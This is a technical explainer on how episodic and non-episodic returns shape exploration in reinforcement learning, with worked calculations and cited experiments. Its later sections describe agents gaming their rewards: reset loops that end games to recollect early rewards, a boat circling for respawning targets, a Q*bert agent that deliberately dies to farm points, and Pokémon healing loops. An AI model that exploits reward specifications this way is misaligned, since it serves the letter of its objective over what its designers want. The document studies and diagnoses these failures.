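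Discounting the next state by γ would shrink all the options by the same factor and leave both choices unchanged.

With these values, an episodic agent jumps only if the chance of success is above 30%, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. A non-episodic agent jumps only if the chance is above 12.5%, because 0.125 × 10 + 0.875 × 2 = 3. If the secret room lies behind a jump that succeeds 20% of the time, only the non-episodic agent will try it, and the episodic agent may never practise the jump enough to improve the odds.

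The start state can have a value of 2 even if nothing near it is new, because Alice can return to the ledge and try the jump again. Suppose she needs 58 moves to get back, finds nothing new on the way, and then faces the same jump, worth 3.6. With γ = 0.99, the start state is worth 0.99^58 × 3.6, or about 2.0.

If the ledge were 200 moves from the start, replaying would take her much longer. The start state would be worth only about 0.4, and the jump about 2.3, so even the non-episodic agent would play safe. With γ = 0.999, the same 200 moves would reduce the value of the next attempt by only 18%. If the values of 10 and 3 stayed the same, the start state would be worth about 4.7 and the jump about 5.8. Ignoring the end signal therefore has little effect on risky choices deep in a game unless the discount factor is high enough for the agent to value its next attempt.

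Burda and colleagues reason that the return should include all the novel states the agent could find in the future, whether in one episode or several. This argument fits a lifetime bonus best. Under a lifetime record, a room the agent has never entered is just as new after a restart as before it. Under an episodic record, the restart also lets the agent earn a bonus for familiar rooms again, which raises the value of the start state for a different reason.

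They also limit the argument to simulated environments. A restart there takes some computing time, whereas a real robot that falls down a staircase may not be able to try again.

### What the end signal gives away

A second reason to ignore the end signal is that using it can make an experiment's results harder to interpret. In their study of curiosity-driven learning, Burda and colleagues point out that the end signal often leaks information about the task. In most games, dying is bad for the score, so an agent that learns to avoid the end of an episode may score well without having explored anything.

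They give the example of an agent that earns +1 for every step it stays alive and 0 when it dies. This reward contains no information about what is new or what scores points. It is still enough for a high score in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, because the agent can only prolong the episode by keeping the ball in play. If the rewards are negative, the agent tries to end the episode as soon as possible.

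The arithmetic shows why both effects depend on the end signal. Add a constant c to the reward on every step. Under a non-episodic return, the sum never stops, so every state gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

whatever the agent does. The constant can't favour one action over another. Under an episodic return with T steps left to play, the gain is

c (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

which depends on T. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, ten more steps are worth about 9.6, a hundred are worth about 63 and a thousand are worth almost 100. The agent gains by making the episode longer. With c = −1, the same amounts are losses, and the agent gains by making it shorter.

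Count bonuses and RND errors are never negative. Dividing them by a running standard deviation, as Burda and colleagues do in both papers, changes their size but not their sign. Under an episodic return, a novelty bonus therefore always partly rewards the agent for staying alive. If even the most familiar state gives a bonus of 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.99 can collect up to 10 in discounted bonuses by surviving, wherever it goes.

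Researchers in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns from demonstrations of a task, have met the same problem. According to *DERAIL* (2020), many imitation learning programs incorrectly give terminal states a value of zero, even though the reward function they learn may be positive or negative everywhere. The paper includes a test environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A program biased toward ending episodes does well in the negative version and badly in the positive one, and a program with the opposite bias does the reverse. Such a bias can make a program's score misleadingly high on any task where it happens to suit the goal.

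*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) examines a method in which a neural network called a discriminator judges how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the demonstrations, and a formula turns that judgement into a reward. When the formula always gave positive rewards, agents survived without completing the task. When it always gave negative rewards, agents in the simpler environments completed the task even if the discriminator's output was a constant 0.5, which meant the demonstrations had no influence. They completed it because doing so ended the episode and stopped the negative rewards.

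### How much survival alone is worth

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) reports scores in seven Atari games for an agent given a constant reward of +1 per step. The researchers had a similar worry to Burda and colleagues. Their method, D-REX, learned a reward function from demonstrations and then squeezed its output into a positive range, so it might have succeeded by rewarding survival. They therefore trained the +1 agent in the same way as D-REX's agents, except for the reward. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and the +1 agent's scores are the best of three training runs.

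| Game | Demonstrator's average score | Score with +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 68.85 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 17,073.75 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 624 |

The agent beat the demonstrator's average score in four of the seven games, scoring about 22 times as much in *Q\*bert*. It scored almost nothing in *Enduro* and *Seaquest*, because a player can prolong an episode indefinitely by doing nothing. Whether the end signal reveals the task therefore depends on the game.

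The same researchers ran into the problem with their learned reward function. Early versions often gave a small positive reward for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it instead of playing. The researchers fixed this by adding demonstrations of doing nothing and ranking them last.

A leak may help a designer who only wants a high score, because it encourages the agent to stay alive. It is a problem when someone wants to know what novelty achieves by itself, because a high score could come from either novelty or the incentive to stay alive.

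### Fifty-four environments without the signal

To separate the two, Burda and colleagues removed the end signal and trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. These were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two mazes, a juggling task and a simulated four-legged robot. The bonus was the agent's error in predicting the features of the next observation. The agents never received the game's score, which the researchers used only to measure performance. Most results are averages of three training runs.

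The agents often scored well anyway. Those using features from an inverse dynamics model outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those using features from a fixed, randomly initialized network did so in 70%. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained at a larger scale discovered 11 levels.

These agents also avoided dying, although they received no signal that dying was different from any other event. Burda and colleagues' explanation is that a game over returns the agent to an area it has seen many times and can predict well. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. Losing the last life brings back the original full wall, which earns little novelty reward. In the earlier formula, V(s_0) is low and V(s′) is high, so a game over lowers the agent's expected return even when the return is non-episodic. That loss depends on how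 much novelty lies ahead, whereas a constant reward for survival would make every long episode attractive.

In *Pong*, a curiosity-driven agent can avoid the end of an episode without playing well. During training, episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising the number of times the ball bounced. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, rallies grew long enough to break the Atari emulator, which began cycling through random background colours.

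Curiosity worked poorly in other games, and in some, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to points elsewhere because designers build games to reward players for discovering new things. If so, the results depend as much on the design of the games as on the bonus.

The study doesn't compare the same curiosity agents trained with and without the end signal. All the agents that learned from curiosity alone trained without it. The researchers restored the signal in an additional experiment on five Atari games, but they also added the game's score and compared agents with and without curiosity. The study therefore shows that agents can learn useful behaviour without the end signal, but not how much the signal would have helped or distorted their learning.

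*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) comes closer to measuring the leak. It compares a "do not die" agent with the published results of the curiosity agents on 47 Atari games. The "do not die" agent kept the end signal and earned a small constant reward on every step. The scores below are scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games better than random |
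|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward, end signal kept | 57.65 | 0.69 | 26 of 47 |
| Curiosity with inverse dynamics features, no end signal | 24.51 | 8.46 | 34 of 47 |
| Curiosity with random features, no end signal | 29.03 | 7.32 | 36 of 47 |

The survival agent had by far the highest mean and by far the lowest median. It must have earned enormous scores in a few games just by surviving, but in a typical game it did little better than random play. This supports the concern about leaks, because averaging over all the games could make a survival bonus look like an excellent exploration method. It also suggests that survival can't explain most of what the curiosity agents learned, because they beat random play in more games without the signal.

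However, the survival agent used a different learning algorithm from the curiosity agents, so some of the difference may come from the algorithm rather than from rewards or end signals. Measuring how much the end signal contributes would require training the same curiosity agent with and without it.

### Pure exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues compared the two returns by training agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the RND bonus as their only reward and varying whether the return stopped at a game over. Losing a single life did not end the episode. They ran each setting five times and measured the average score per episode and the number of rooms the agent found during training.

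The non-episodic agents did better on both measures. The number of rooms is the more direct test because the agents were looking for novelty and never saw the score. With γ = 0.999, they found more rooms than with γ = 0.99, and one run reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Four of the five runs at γ = 0.999 had a best episode of 6,700 points. For comparison, the average human score given in the paper is 4,753, although an agent's best episode is higher than its average.

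The agents did not always score that highly. They earned points by picking up keys and opening doors, which they had to do to reach new rooms. Once those actions had become familiar, the bonus for them shrank and the agents had no reason to repeat them.

Both findings fit the calculations for Alice. The rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* lie behind deadly obstacles, so an agent that counts no reward after a game over has good reason to stay in the rooms it can reach safely. A higher discount factor raises the value of trying again after a long walk back. But it also raises the value of distant novelty within the same episode, and the experiment does not show which effect mattered. When agents also received the game's score, the advantage in number of rooms was smaller and raising the novelty discount to 0.999 hurt performance, as a later section explains.

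Five runs are few for this game. Elsewhere in the paper, Burda and colleagues repeated one of their best settings with ten runs, and the average differed greatly from the earlier five-run average. They think this is probably because results depend on a few all-or-nothing choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, though they had also changed their code in the meantime. Such chance differences could also affect a comparison of episodic and non-episodic returns. The number of rooms found in the best run is especially sensitive to luck.

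Results for novelty bonuses also depend on implementation, which can determine whether RND works at all. Yuan and colleagues compared their own implementations of several bonuses with earlier published results. On a MiniGrid task in which the agent must find a key and open a door, RND's success rate after 10 million steps was 0% in earlier work and 60% in their version. On a smaller map, the rates after 1 million steps were 0% and 82%. A difference in returns measured with one implementation on one game may therefore not carry over to others.

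### A later test of learning across episodes

Later experiments have tested questions related to the 2018 RND comparison without repeating it. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to produce intrinsic rewards that would help a new agent learn quickly. In one version, they judged the network by the agent's task reward over its whole lifetime of many episodes, and in the other by its task reward in each episode.

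One of their environments contains three objects, A, B and C, whose values are drawn at the start of each lifetime and then stay fixed. A's value is between −1 and 1, B's is between −0.5 and 0, and C's is between 0 and 0.5. If the agent collects one object per episode, C is the best choice for a single episode, because its average value is 0.25, compared with 0 for A. But an agent that tries both once and then sticks with the better one earns about 0.40 per episode from then on. Trying A is therefore worthwhile over the lifetime even though it lowers the expected reward for that episode, much like Alice's jump.

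The lifetime objective did better in this environment and in two others, one where the values of A and C swap from time to time and one where the agent needs a key to open boxes. Zheng and colleagues explain that an episodic value estimate penalises an episode that turns out badly, even if the agent learned something useful from it. The network trained on lifetime returns learned to send the agent to A in one episode and C in the next, then back to whichever was worth more.

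The fourth environment was an empty room with a hidden goal, and the researchers do not list it among those where the lifetime objective helped. An episode there ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent can search new places without having to accept a bad ending.

These results support the reasoning behind non-episodic returns, but they do not replicate the RND result. Zheng and colleagues varied the return used to train the reward network, which was a sum of task rewards. The agent itself always learned from an episodic return of intrinsic rewards. Their work also shows that an agent can explore across episodes with an episodic return if its reward function retains information from earlier episodes and rewards the right risks.

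### When danger is novel

Dying and surviving often earn different immediate bonuses, although the derivation of what the agent loses at a game over assumed they earn the same. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus during an episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* and found that many of its spikes came at meaningful events, such as picking up an object, narrowly escaping an enemy, or losing a life.

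If i_die is the bonus for dying and i_live the bonus for surviving, the cost of a game over under a non-episodic return becomes

i_live − i_die + γ [V(s′) − V(s_0)]

A large enough i_die can outweigh the rest. Under an episodic return, V(s_0) drops out but i_die remains. Suppose failing the jump shows Alice an unfamiliar scene worth a bonus of 1.5. The jump is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3.2 even under the episodic return, so the cautious agent jumps too. With a lifetime record, this attraction fades as the agent sees the same death again. It can last longer in a game with many different ways to die.

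Burda and colleagues also noticed that RND agents often repeated risky moves once they had collected all the points they could reliably get. These agents received both the game's score and a novelty bonus, with an episodic return for the score and a non-episodic return for the bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

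Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach and so make up little of the agent's past experience. The predictor network has trained on few images of an agent in mid-air above a skull, so its error on them stays high. An agent skilled enough to survive the jump can collect that bonus repeatedly until the predictor's error falls.

The returns may have contributed to the agents' behavior around the skulls. An agent that expects no more points has little score to lose from a game over, and with a non-episodic novelty return it also loses less in future bonuses. Burda and colleagues did not report whether agents with episodic novelty returns behaved differently around the skulls, so this part of the explanation is untested.

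## How restarting the game becomes the best-paid strategy

With a non-episodic return, an agent takes more risks in search of novelty, which is often what the designer wants. Burda and colleagues warn in a single sentence that using the same kind of return for the game's own score could lead to a reset loop, in which the agent keeps ending the game to collect an early reward again. The definitions of the two returns are enough to calculate how strong this incentive would be. Unless a source is named, the numbers below are calculated this way, not measured in trained agents.

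### A loop worth more than the treasure

In a longer version of the small game, with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent can reach the key on step 5 and earn a reward of 1. If it grabs the key with a reckless jump, it lands in a pit on the same step and the game ends. If it takes the key carefully, it can go through the passage and reach the treasure on step 100, which earns a reward of 10 and also ends the game. After either ending, a new episode begins on the next step.

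With an episodic return, the reckless jump is worth 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The careful route is worth 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁹⁹ × 10, or about 4.66, so the agent goes for the treasure.

With a non-episodic return, the agent that jumps is back in the start room with the key on the floor again. It picks up a key every five steps:

0.99⁴ + 0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁴ + … = 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 19.6

The careful agent also starts again after each game, but only every 100 steps:

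4.66 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 7.35

| | Reset loop | Route to the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic return | 0.96 | 4.66 |
| Non-episodic return | 19.6 | 7.35 |

A different discount factor would not change the order in the bottom row. After taking the key, the careful agent needs another 95 steps to reach the treasure. In that time, the looping agent takes 19 more keys. Without discounting, the treasure would have to be worth more than 19 to make up for them. Discounting raises this threshold, because most of those keys arrive before the treasure does. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 31.

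An untrained agent will also find the five-step loop long before it finds the hundred-step path to the treasure, so it may settle into the loop without ever having seen the treasure.

### When a reset loop pays

Suppose a strategy takes T steps from one start to the next and collects a discounted return of A each time. Under a non-episodic return, repeating it forever is worth

A + γ^T A + γ^(2T) A + … = A / (1 − γ^T)

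If γ is close to 1 and the cycle is short, the non-episodic return from repeating a cycle is roughly its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The loop earns 1 point every 5 steps, or 0.2 per step, and the route earns 11 points every 100 steps, or 0.11 per step. An agent with a non-episodic return compares strategies roughly by what they earn per step, rather than per game as it would with an episodic return.

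A reset loop pays only if two conditions hold:

- The reset renews the reward. If the key stayed gone after the first episode, the jump would earn 1 once and nothing afterwards.
- The return crosses the reset. If it stopped at the game over, the keys in later episodes would add nothing to the value of jumping.

When both conditions hold, the agent gains by ending the game whenever the start state is worth more than the state it gives up. In the example, the start state is worth 19.6 to an agent that loops. After taking the key, the agent could instead continue to the treasure and then start looping, but this is worth only about 11.4.

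The agent also needs a quick way to end the episode. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a long role-playing game in which only a step limit ended the episode. The limit began at 10,240 steps and grew by 2,048 for each story event the agent completed. Losing a battle didn't end the episode sooner, so those agents had no quick way to restart.

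Restarting can also increase an agent's return by getting it out of trouble. In simulated walking tasks, designers commonly end the episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). This saves computing time and spares the robot the energy penalties it would incur while thrashing on the ground. Under a non-episodic return, the reset would also put a fallen robot back on its feet without any effort on its part. Falling over could then lose less reward than any other way out of an awkward position.

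### A lifetime bonus wears the loop out

Now suppose the key earns nothing, and the agent instead receives a lifetime count bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to the key's square. The reset returns the agent to the start room but leaves the count alone. Counting only this square, the loop is worth

0.99⁴ × 1 + 0.99⁹ × 1/√2 + 0.99¹⁴ × 1/√3 + … ≈ 6.5

at the outset. After 100 visits, continuing the loop is worth about 1.8, and after 10,000 visits about 0.2.

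Squares the agent has never visited still earn 1 each. If all 95 squares beyond the key were new, a first walk along them would add about 58 to the return, and the loop would be the worse choice from the start. Even a single unvisited room at the far end eventually becomes worth more than the loop. As calculated earlier, a reward on step 100 must be worth about 31 keys to beat the loop. An unvisited room earns 1, so it reaches that ratio once the key's square earns less than 1/31, after roughly 960 visits.

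A non-episodic return is therefore much safer for a lifetime bonus than for the game's score. An agent may restart on purpose for a while, but the bonus from doing so keeps shrinking. The same should hold for RND as long as the predictor network keeps improving on the states in the loop. If its error on some of those states stopped falling, they would keep producing a bonus, and the agent would have less reason to leave the loop.

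Dividing bonuses by a running standard deviation, as Burda and colleagues do, doesn't restore the loop's advantage, because it enlarges a diminished bonus and the bonus for an unfamiliar room by the same factor.

### An episodic bonus renews it in full

An episodic bonus meets the first condition by design, because the learning system clears the record at every reset. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 1 for each square it enters for the first time in the episode. The area around the start is open, so the agent finds a new square on each of its first 10 steps. After that, new squares are harder to reach, and it finds one every 5 steps. It can reach a pit and die in 2 steps from anywhere.

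| | Die after 10 steps | Die after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New squares per episode | 10 | 28 |
| Steps per episode, including 2 to die | 12 | 102 |
| New squares per step | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Episodic return, γ = 0.99 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Non-episodic return, γ = 0.99 | 84.2 | 31.4 |

Staying finds nearly three times as many squares per episode, so an agent with an episodic return would stay. With a non-episodic return, the agent does better by covering the easy ground, killing itself and covering the same ground again. Unlike the reward for the loop under a lifetime bonus, the reward for this loop never shrinks, so the agent still earns 10 on its thousandth pass.

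Under a non-episodic return, the agent should restart roughly when its rate of finding new squares falls below its average over a whole cycle, including the time it takes to die. Here the rate drops from 1 per step to 0.2 after step 10, well below the short cycle's average of 0.83. If dying took 40 steps instead of 2, restarting and staying would both earn 0.2 per step, and if it took longer, staying would earn more.

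Agents learn to save steps when they are rewarded for reaching new places. Pleines and colleagues gave their agents a first-visit bonus of 0.005 for each map coordinate not yet visited in the episode. When they multiplied that bonus by ten, the agents explored almost exclusively and avoided even battles and menus to save steps. Only 4% of episodes included a win against the first gym leader, compared with 99% at the original weight. These agents couldn't end an episode early, so the experiment didn't test deliberate restarts, but it does show that agents learn to give up other rewards to reach new squares faster.

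E3B's bonus rises especially sharply after a reset. In the earlier example, a reset raised the bonus for a corridor state from about 0.24 to 10. If the return included rewards from after the reset, an agent could collect most of its bonus just by being sent back to the start.

When a bonus combines an episodic record with a lifetime one, a reset renews only the episodic part. Henaff and colleagues multiply an episodic first-visit indicator by a lifetime count bonus, so the reward for repeatedly resetting and revisiting states near the start would fade as the lifetime counts grew. In *Never Give Up*, the lifetime factor never drops below 1, so each reset would renew at least the full episodic bonus. If the return included rewards from after the reset, the agent could keep earning reward from this loop for as long as training lasted.

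### Restarting to draw a new map

A lifetime novelty bonus shrinks as the agent repeats a restart loop, because each restart returns it to places it already knows. If each reset generates a new map, however, restarting may itself be a source of novelty.

How long this lasts depends on how many maps there are and on whether the record treats the rooms of different maps as different states. If it does, as a count of whole screen images would, and the number of maps is unlimited, the first ten squares of every episode earn the full bonus, even under a lifetime record. The table above then applies unchanged, and the agent earns more by visiting only the start of one map after another than by exploring any of them fully.

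With a limited number of maps, the bonus from restarting shrinks more slowly than on a single map. After 1,000 restarts on ten maps, the agent has seen the beginning of each map about 100 times, and entering a square there earns the agent a bonus of about 1/10, compared with about 1/32 on a single map. Henaff and colleagues note that environments built from simulated houses typically have between 20 and 1,000 houses. With 1,000 houses, the bonus at the entrance would take about 100,000 restarts to fall to 1/10.

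If the record counts only the agent's position, new maps do not help. The same coordinates come up on every map, so the lifetime count near the start keeps rising whatever the rooms look like.

Restarting to get a new map can also increase task reward. Suppose half the maps have a treasure 10 steps from the start and the other half have one 200 steps away. The agent can tell immediately which kind of map it has, and it can die in 2 steps.

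- If it plays every map, it finds two treasures in 210 steps on average, or about 0.0095 per step.
- If it dies on every hard map, it finds one treasure for every 12 steps, or about 0.083 per step. On average it abandons one hard map for each easy one.

With a non-episodic return, the second strategy yields almost nine times as much reward per step. With an episodic return, dying on a hard map is worth nothing, while the distant treasure is still worth 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 14% of its full value, so the agent keeps walking. The non-episodic version would be a poor choice for a designer who wants an agent that can cope with any map, because the agent would get hardly any practice on the difficult ones.

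In the MultiRoom task with unlimited maps, an agent could restart this way at any time by touching a lava wall.

### Charging for resets

A designer who wants to keep the non-episodic return can subtract a fixed charge c from the reward every time the game ends. In the first example, the loop pays the charge every 5 steps and the route pays it every 100 steps. Their values become

loop: 19.6 × (1 − c)

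route: 7.35 − 0.58c

These are equal when c is about 0.64, and a higher c makes the treasure the better choice. Slower resets have a similar effect. If the agent had to wait ten steps after every game over, the route would be worth slightly more than the loop.

The right charge depends on the loop it is meant to prevent. In the example with the episodic bonus, a charge of 0.64 would make almost no difference. Comparing rewards per step, the designer would have to charge 7.6 before staying for 100 steps became as good as dying after 10:

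(10 − 7.6)/12 = (28 − 7.6)/102 = 0.2

The designer would need to know which loop in the game earns the most reward to set the penalty for restarting in advance, and an agent may find a loop that the designer overlooked.

With the charge, the agent loses an extra c at every game over, even an accidental one. This makes the agent more cautious about all risks, including the ones a non-episodic return was supposed to encourage. Without the charge, Alice needs a 12.5% chance of success before she jumps. A charge of 0.64 would raise that to about 19%, and a charge of 2, the whole value of her start state, would raise it to the 30% she needs under an episodic return. These figures are calculated with the other values in her example held fixed, but in practice the charge would lower those values too.

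Penalizing only deliberate restarts would avoid this side effect, but the learning system would have to distinguish deliberate falls from accidental ones. Burda and colleagues instead end the return for the score at game over and let the return for novelty continue into the next game, which requires separate value estimates for the two.

### Whether the loop is a hack

The looping agent does exactly what its objective rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes this point about an agent that finds a software bug in its reward function and exploits it to get a very high reward. To the agent, the bug is just how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy.

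*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes two ways an agent can get more reward than intended. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a mistake in how the designer specified the reward, and in *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The reset loop is gaming, since every key is really there and the game scores it correctly. It is a slightly unusual case because the reward function may be fine and the mistake is in where the designer stops summing rewards. In the first example, rewards of 1 for the key and 10 for the treasure lead the agent to the treasure under one return and to the loop under the other.

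Whether the restart loop counts as a hack depends on what the designer wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward. The loop is a hack if the true aim is a high score per game, because it lowers the score from 11 to 1. But it raises the scoring rate from 0.11 to 0.2 points per step, so it is the better strategy if the true aim is points per unit of time.

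For some tasks, a high rate is the real goal. Suppose the squares in the earlier table are apples that a robot picks. The robot can pick 10 apples from a tree in its first 10 steps, but the rest are hard to reach and take 5 steps each. Walking to the next tree takes 2 steps. In a large orchard with plenty of fruit, the owner wants the robot to move on after 10 apples. It would be a mistake here to treat each tree as an episode and stop the return there, because the robot would keep picking at 0.2 apples per step when it could average 0.83 by moving on.

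In most games used in exploration research, the score within each game matters. Burda and colleagues report the average score per episode, and by that measure a player who dies every five steps has not learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. If researchers judge an agent by its score per game, a non-episodic return for the score trains it for a different goal, because that return also counts points from later games.

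The loop is clearly an error when nobody chose the return that produced it. The factor 1 − d in the learning target, which programmers call a *terminal mask*, is easy to leave out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a "terminal bug" among the faults to look for and advises checking whether the code applies these masks. It also recommends logging the task's real measures separately from the training reward. For a reset loop, episode length and score per game would be useful to log, because both would drop as the agent learned to loop, even while its estimated return was rising.

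### Rewards that come back without a restart

The best-known example of an agent circling for points doesn't involve restarting the game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

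Both conditions for a reset loop hold here, on a smaller scale. The game resets the targets, which renews the reward, and the return covers many laps because they all fall within one episode. Stopping the return at the end of the episode would therefore not prevent the circling, although it is enough to prevent a loop built on game overs. The designer would have to change the reward or the targets. Dharna and colleagues draw the related lesson that whether a reward function is safe depends on the environment it is used in. If items along a path reappear, an agent rewarded for collecting them can do so repeatedly without moving on, even though the reward looks reasonable.

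They also report a similar case from a set of small battles built on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One of the game's races has shields that recover over time. The agents let these shields recover and then damaged them again, instead of finishing the enemies off.

Pleines and colleagues found a similar loop in *Pokémon Red*. Their agent earned a reward whenever its creatures regained health, and lost nothing when they were hurt. With one choice of starting creature, the agent learned to fight wild opponents that drained its health while it drained theirs, so the battles went on almost endlessly and kept producing healing rewards. It healed about 399 times per episode, compared with about 13 for the standard agent, and never reached Cerulean City, home of the second gym leader. Without the healing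 reward, agents with the same creature reached that city in 26% of episodes. But removing the reward generally made the other agents worse, because the reward had also taught them to visit the healing centres.

Novelty can also return without a restart. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, who rewarded an earlier *Pokémon Red* agent for reaching screens that did not closely match any it had stored. The agent left its starting room quickly but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new combinations of pixels. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

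### An agent that dies for points

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, report an agent that did learn to die to raise its score. They trained agents on eight Atari games with an *evolution strategy*. In each round, this method made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, had each one play an episode, and combined the alterations of the 50 highest-scoring copies to produce the next network.

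One of the games was *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while being chased by enemies. In one solution, the agent first collected some points, then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win an extra life, so it could keep repeating this.

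This is close to the loop that Burda and colleagues warn about, although it requires only losing a life, not a game over. The enemy comes back after each death, so the agent can earn the same reward again. The return includes rewards earned after a death because Chrabaszcz and colleagues let an episode continue through several lives, so that agents could learn strategies spanning more than one. The evolution strategy selected networks by their total game score, without discounting, and an episode could last up to 25,000 steps. If the researchers had ended the episode at the first death, the extra life would have been worthless and the agent could have killed an enemy this way only once per episode.

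The same paper describes a second *Q\*bert* solution that exploited a bug to score nearly a million points, without relying on dying. In *Alien*, another agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and collected points for each new one. Like the boat in the lagoon, it relied on sources of points that reappeared within a single life.

The *Q\*bert* case comes from watching recordings of trained agents, and the researchers ran each setting only three times, so it does not show how often such loops arise. It does show that a learning method can find one without any hint from the designer. The agent found the loop from its total score across deaths alone, without a novelty bonus, value estimates or bootstrapping.

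Frequent deaths are weaker evidence. In *Pokémon Red*, a player whose whole team faints "blacks out" and reappears at the last healing centre visited, or at home if they haven't visited one. The standard agent of Pleines and colleagues blacked out about 9 times per episode, compared with about 2 for skilled human players over the same part of the game. The researchers describe blackouts as a setback, particularly for agents trained without the healing reward, which rarely visited a centre and had to walk all the way back from the first town. An agent could in principle use blackouts to travel back without walking, but these agents may just have been bad at battles. To find out whether an agent is dying on purpose, researchers could remove what it gains by dying, retrain it, and see whether it dies less often.

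## Separate value estimates for task reward and novelty

To prevent reset loops without discouraging worthwhile risks, Burda and colleagues use an episodic return for the score and a non-episodic return for novelty, and train the agent to estimate the value of each separately.

### Why one estimate is not enough

A return is a sum of rewards, so the total splits into a part from the score and a part from novelty, and so does its estimated value:

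R = R_E + R_I

V = V_E + V_I

The subscript E stands for the extrinsic reward and I for the intrinsic reward.

If a game over sends the agent to a start state worth 1.8 in future points and 1.3 in future novelty, the learning target for the fatal step should include the novelty but not the points. A single estimate would combine them into 3.1, and the algorithm could only remove the whole amount by applying the end flag or keep it all by ignoring the flag. With two estimates, the algorithm can apply the flag only to V_E, the estimate for points.

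Separate estimates also allow task reward and novelty reward to have different discount factors. Both estimates can come from one neural network with two *value heads*, output layers that each produce one number. The agent still has a single policy, which it trains on the two estimates combined.

### The algorithm step by step

Burda and colleagues train their agents with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which alternates between collecting a batch of play and making the actions that turned out better than expected slightly more likely. Each batch, called a *rollout*, covers a fixed number of consecutive steps. It may start or stop in the middle of an episode and may contain several resets. In most of the RND experiments, a rollout was 128 steps from each of 128 copies of the game.

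For every rollout, the learning system does the following:

1. It records the score reward e_t, the RND error i_t and the end flag d_t at each step.
2. It divides each RND error by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the novelty returns.
3. It works backwards through the rollout to compute the extrinsic returns, applying the end flag.
4. It computes the novelty returns in the same way, but without the flag.
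5. It compares each return with the matching value estimate, which gives two *advantages* per step. An advantage measures how much better things went than the estimate predicted.
6. It adds the two advantages and uses the sum to update the policy.
7. It trains each value head on its own return, and trains the RND predictor on the states the agent has just visited.

The returns in steps 3 and 4 are

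G^E_t = e_t + γ_E (1 − d_t) G^E_{t+1}

G^I_t = i_t + γ_I G^I_{t+1}

After the last step of the rollout, the value heads' estimates stand in for the returns still to come.

Dividing by the standard deviation in step 2 keeps the bonus on a steady scale, since raw RND errors differ greatly between games and shrink during training. If the raw errors are 0.02, 0.008 and 0.016 and the standard deviation is 0.04, the agent receives bonuses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Yuan and colleagues tested eight bonuses and found that, with almost all of them, agents failed to explore without some kind of rescaling. In *Super Mario Bros.*, rescaling by the smallest and largest bonus was more robust than dividing by a standard deviation.

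Burda and colleagues also limit each score reward to between −1 and 1, and by default they give the score twice as much weight as novelty. In the small game, this limit would make the treasure worth no more than the key.

### A rollout with a game over in the middle

The table follows three steps, using equal weights and a discount factor of 0.9 for both rewards. The agent scores a point and dies on step 2, so step 3 belongs to a new episode. The state after step 3 is worth 2 in future points and 1 in future novelty. The value estimates for the three steps are made up.

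| | Step 1 | Step 2 (game over) | Step 3 (new episode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Extrinsic return | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Novelty return | 1.733 | 1.37 | 1.3 |
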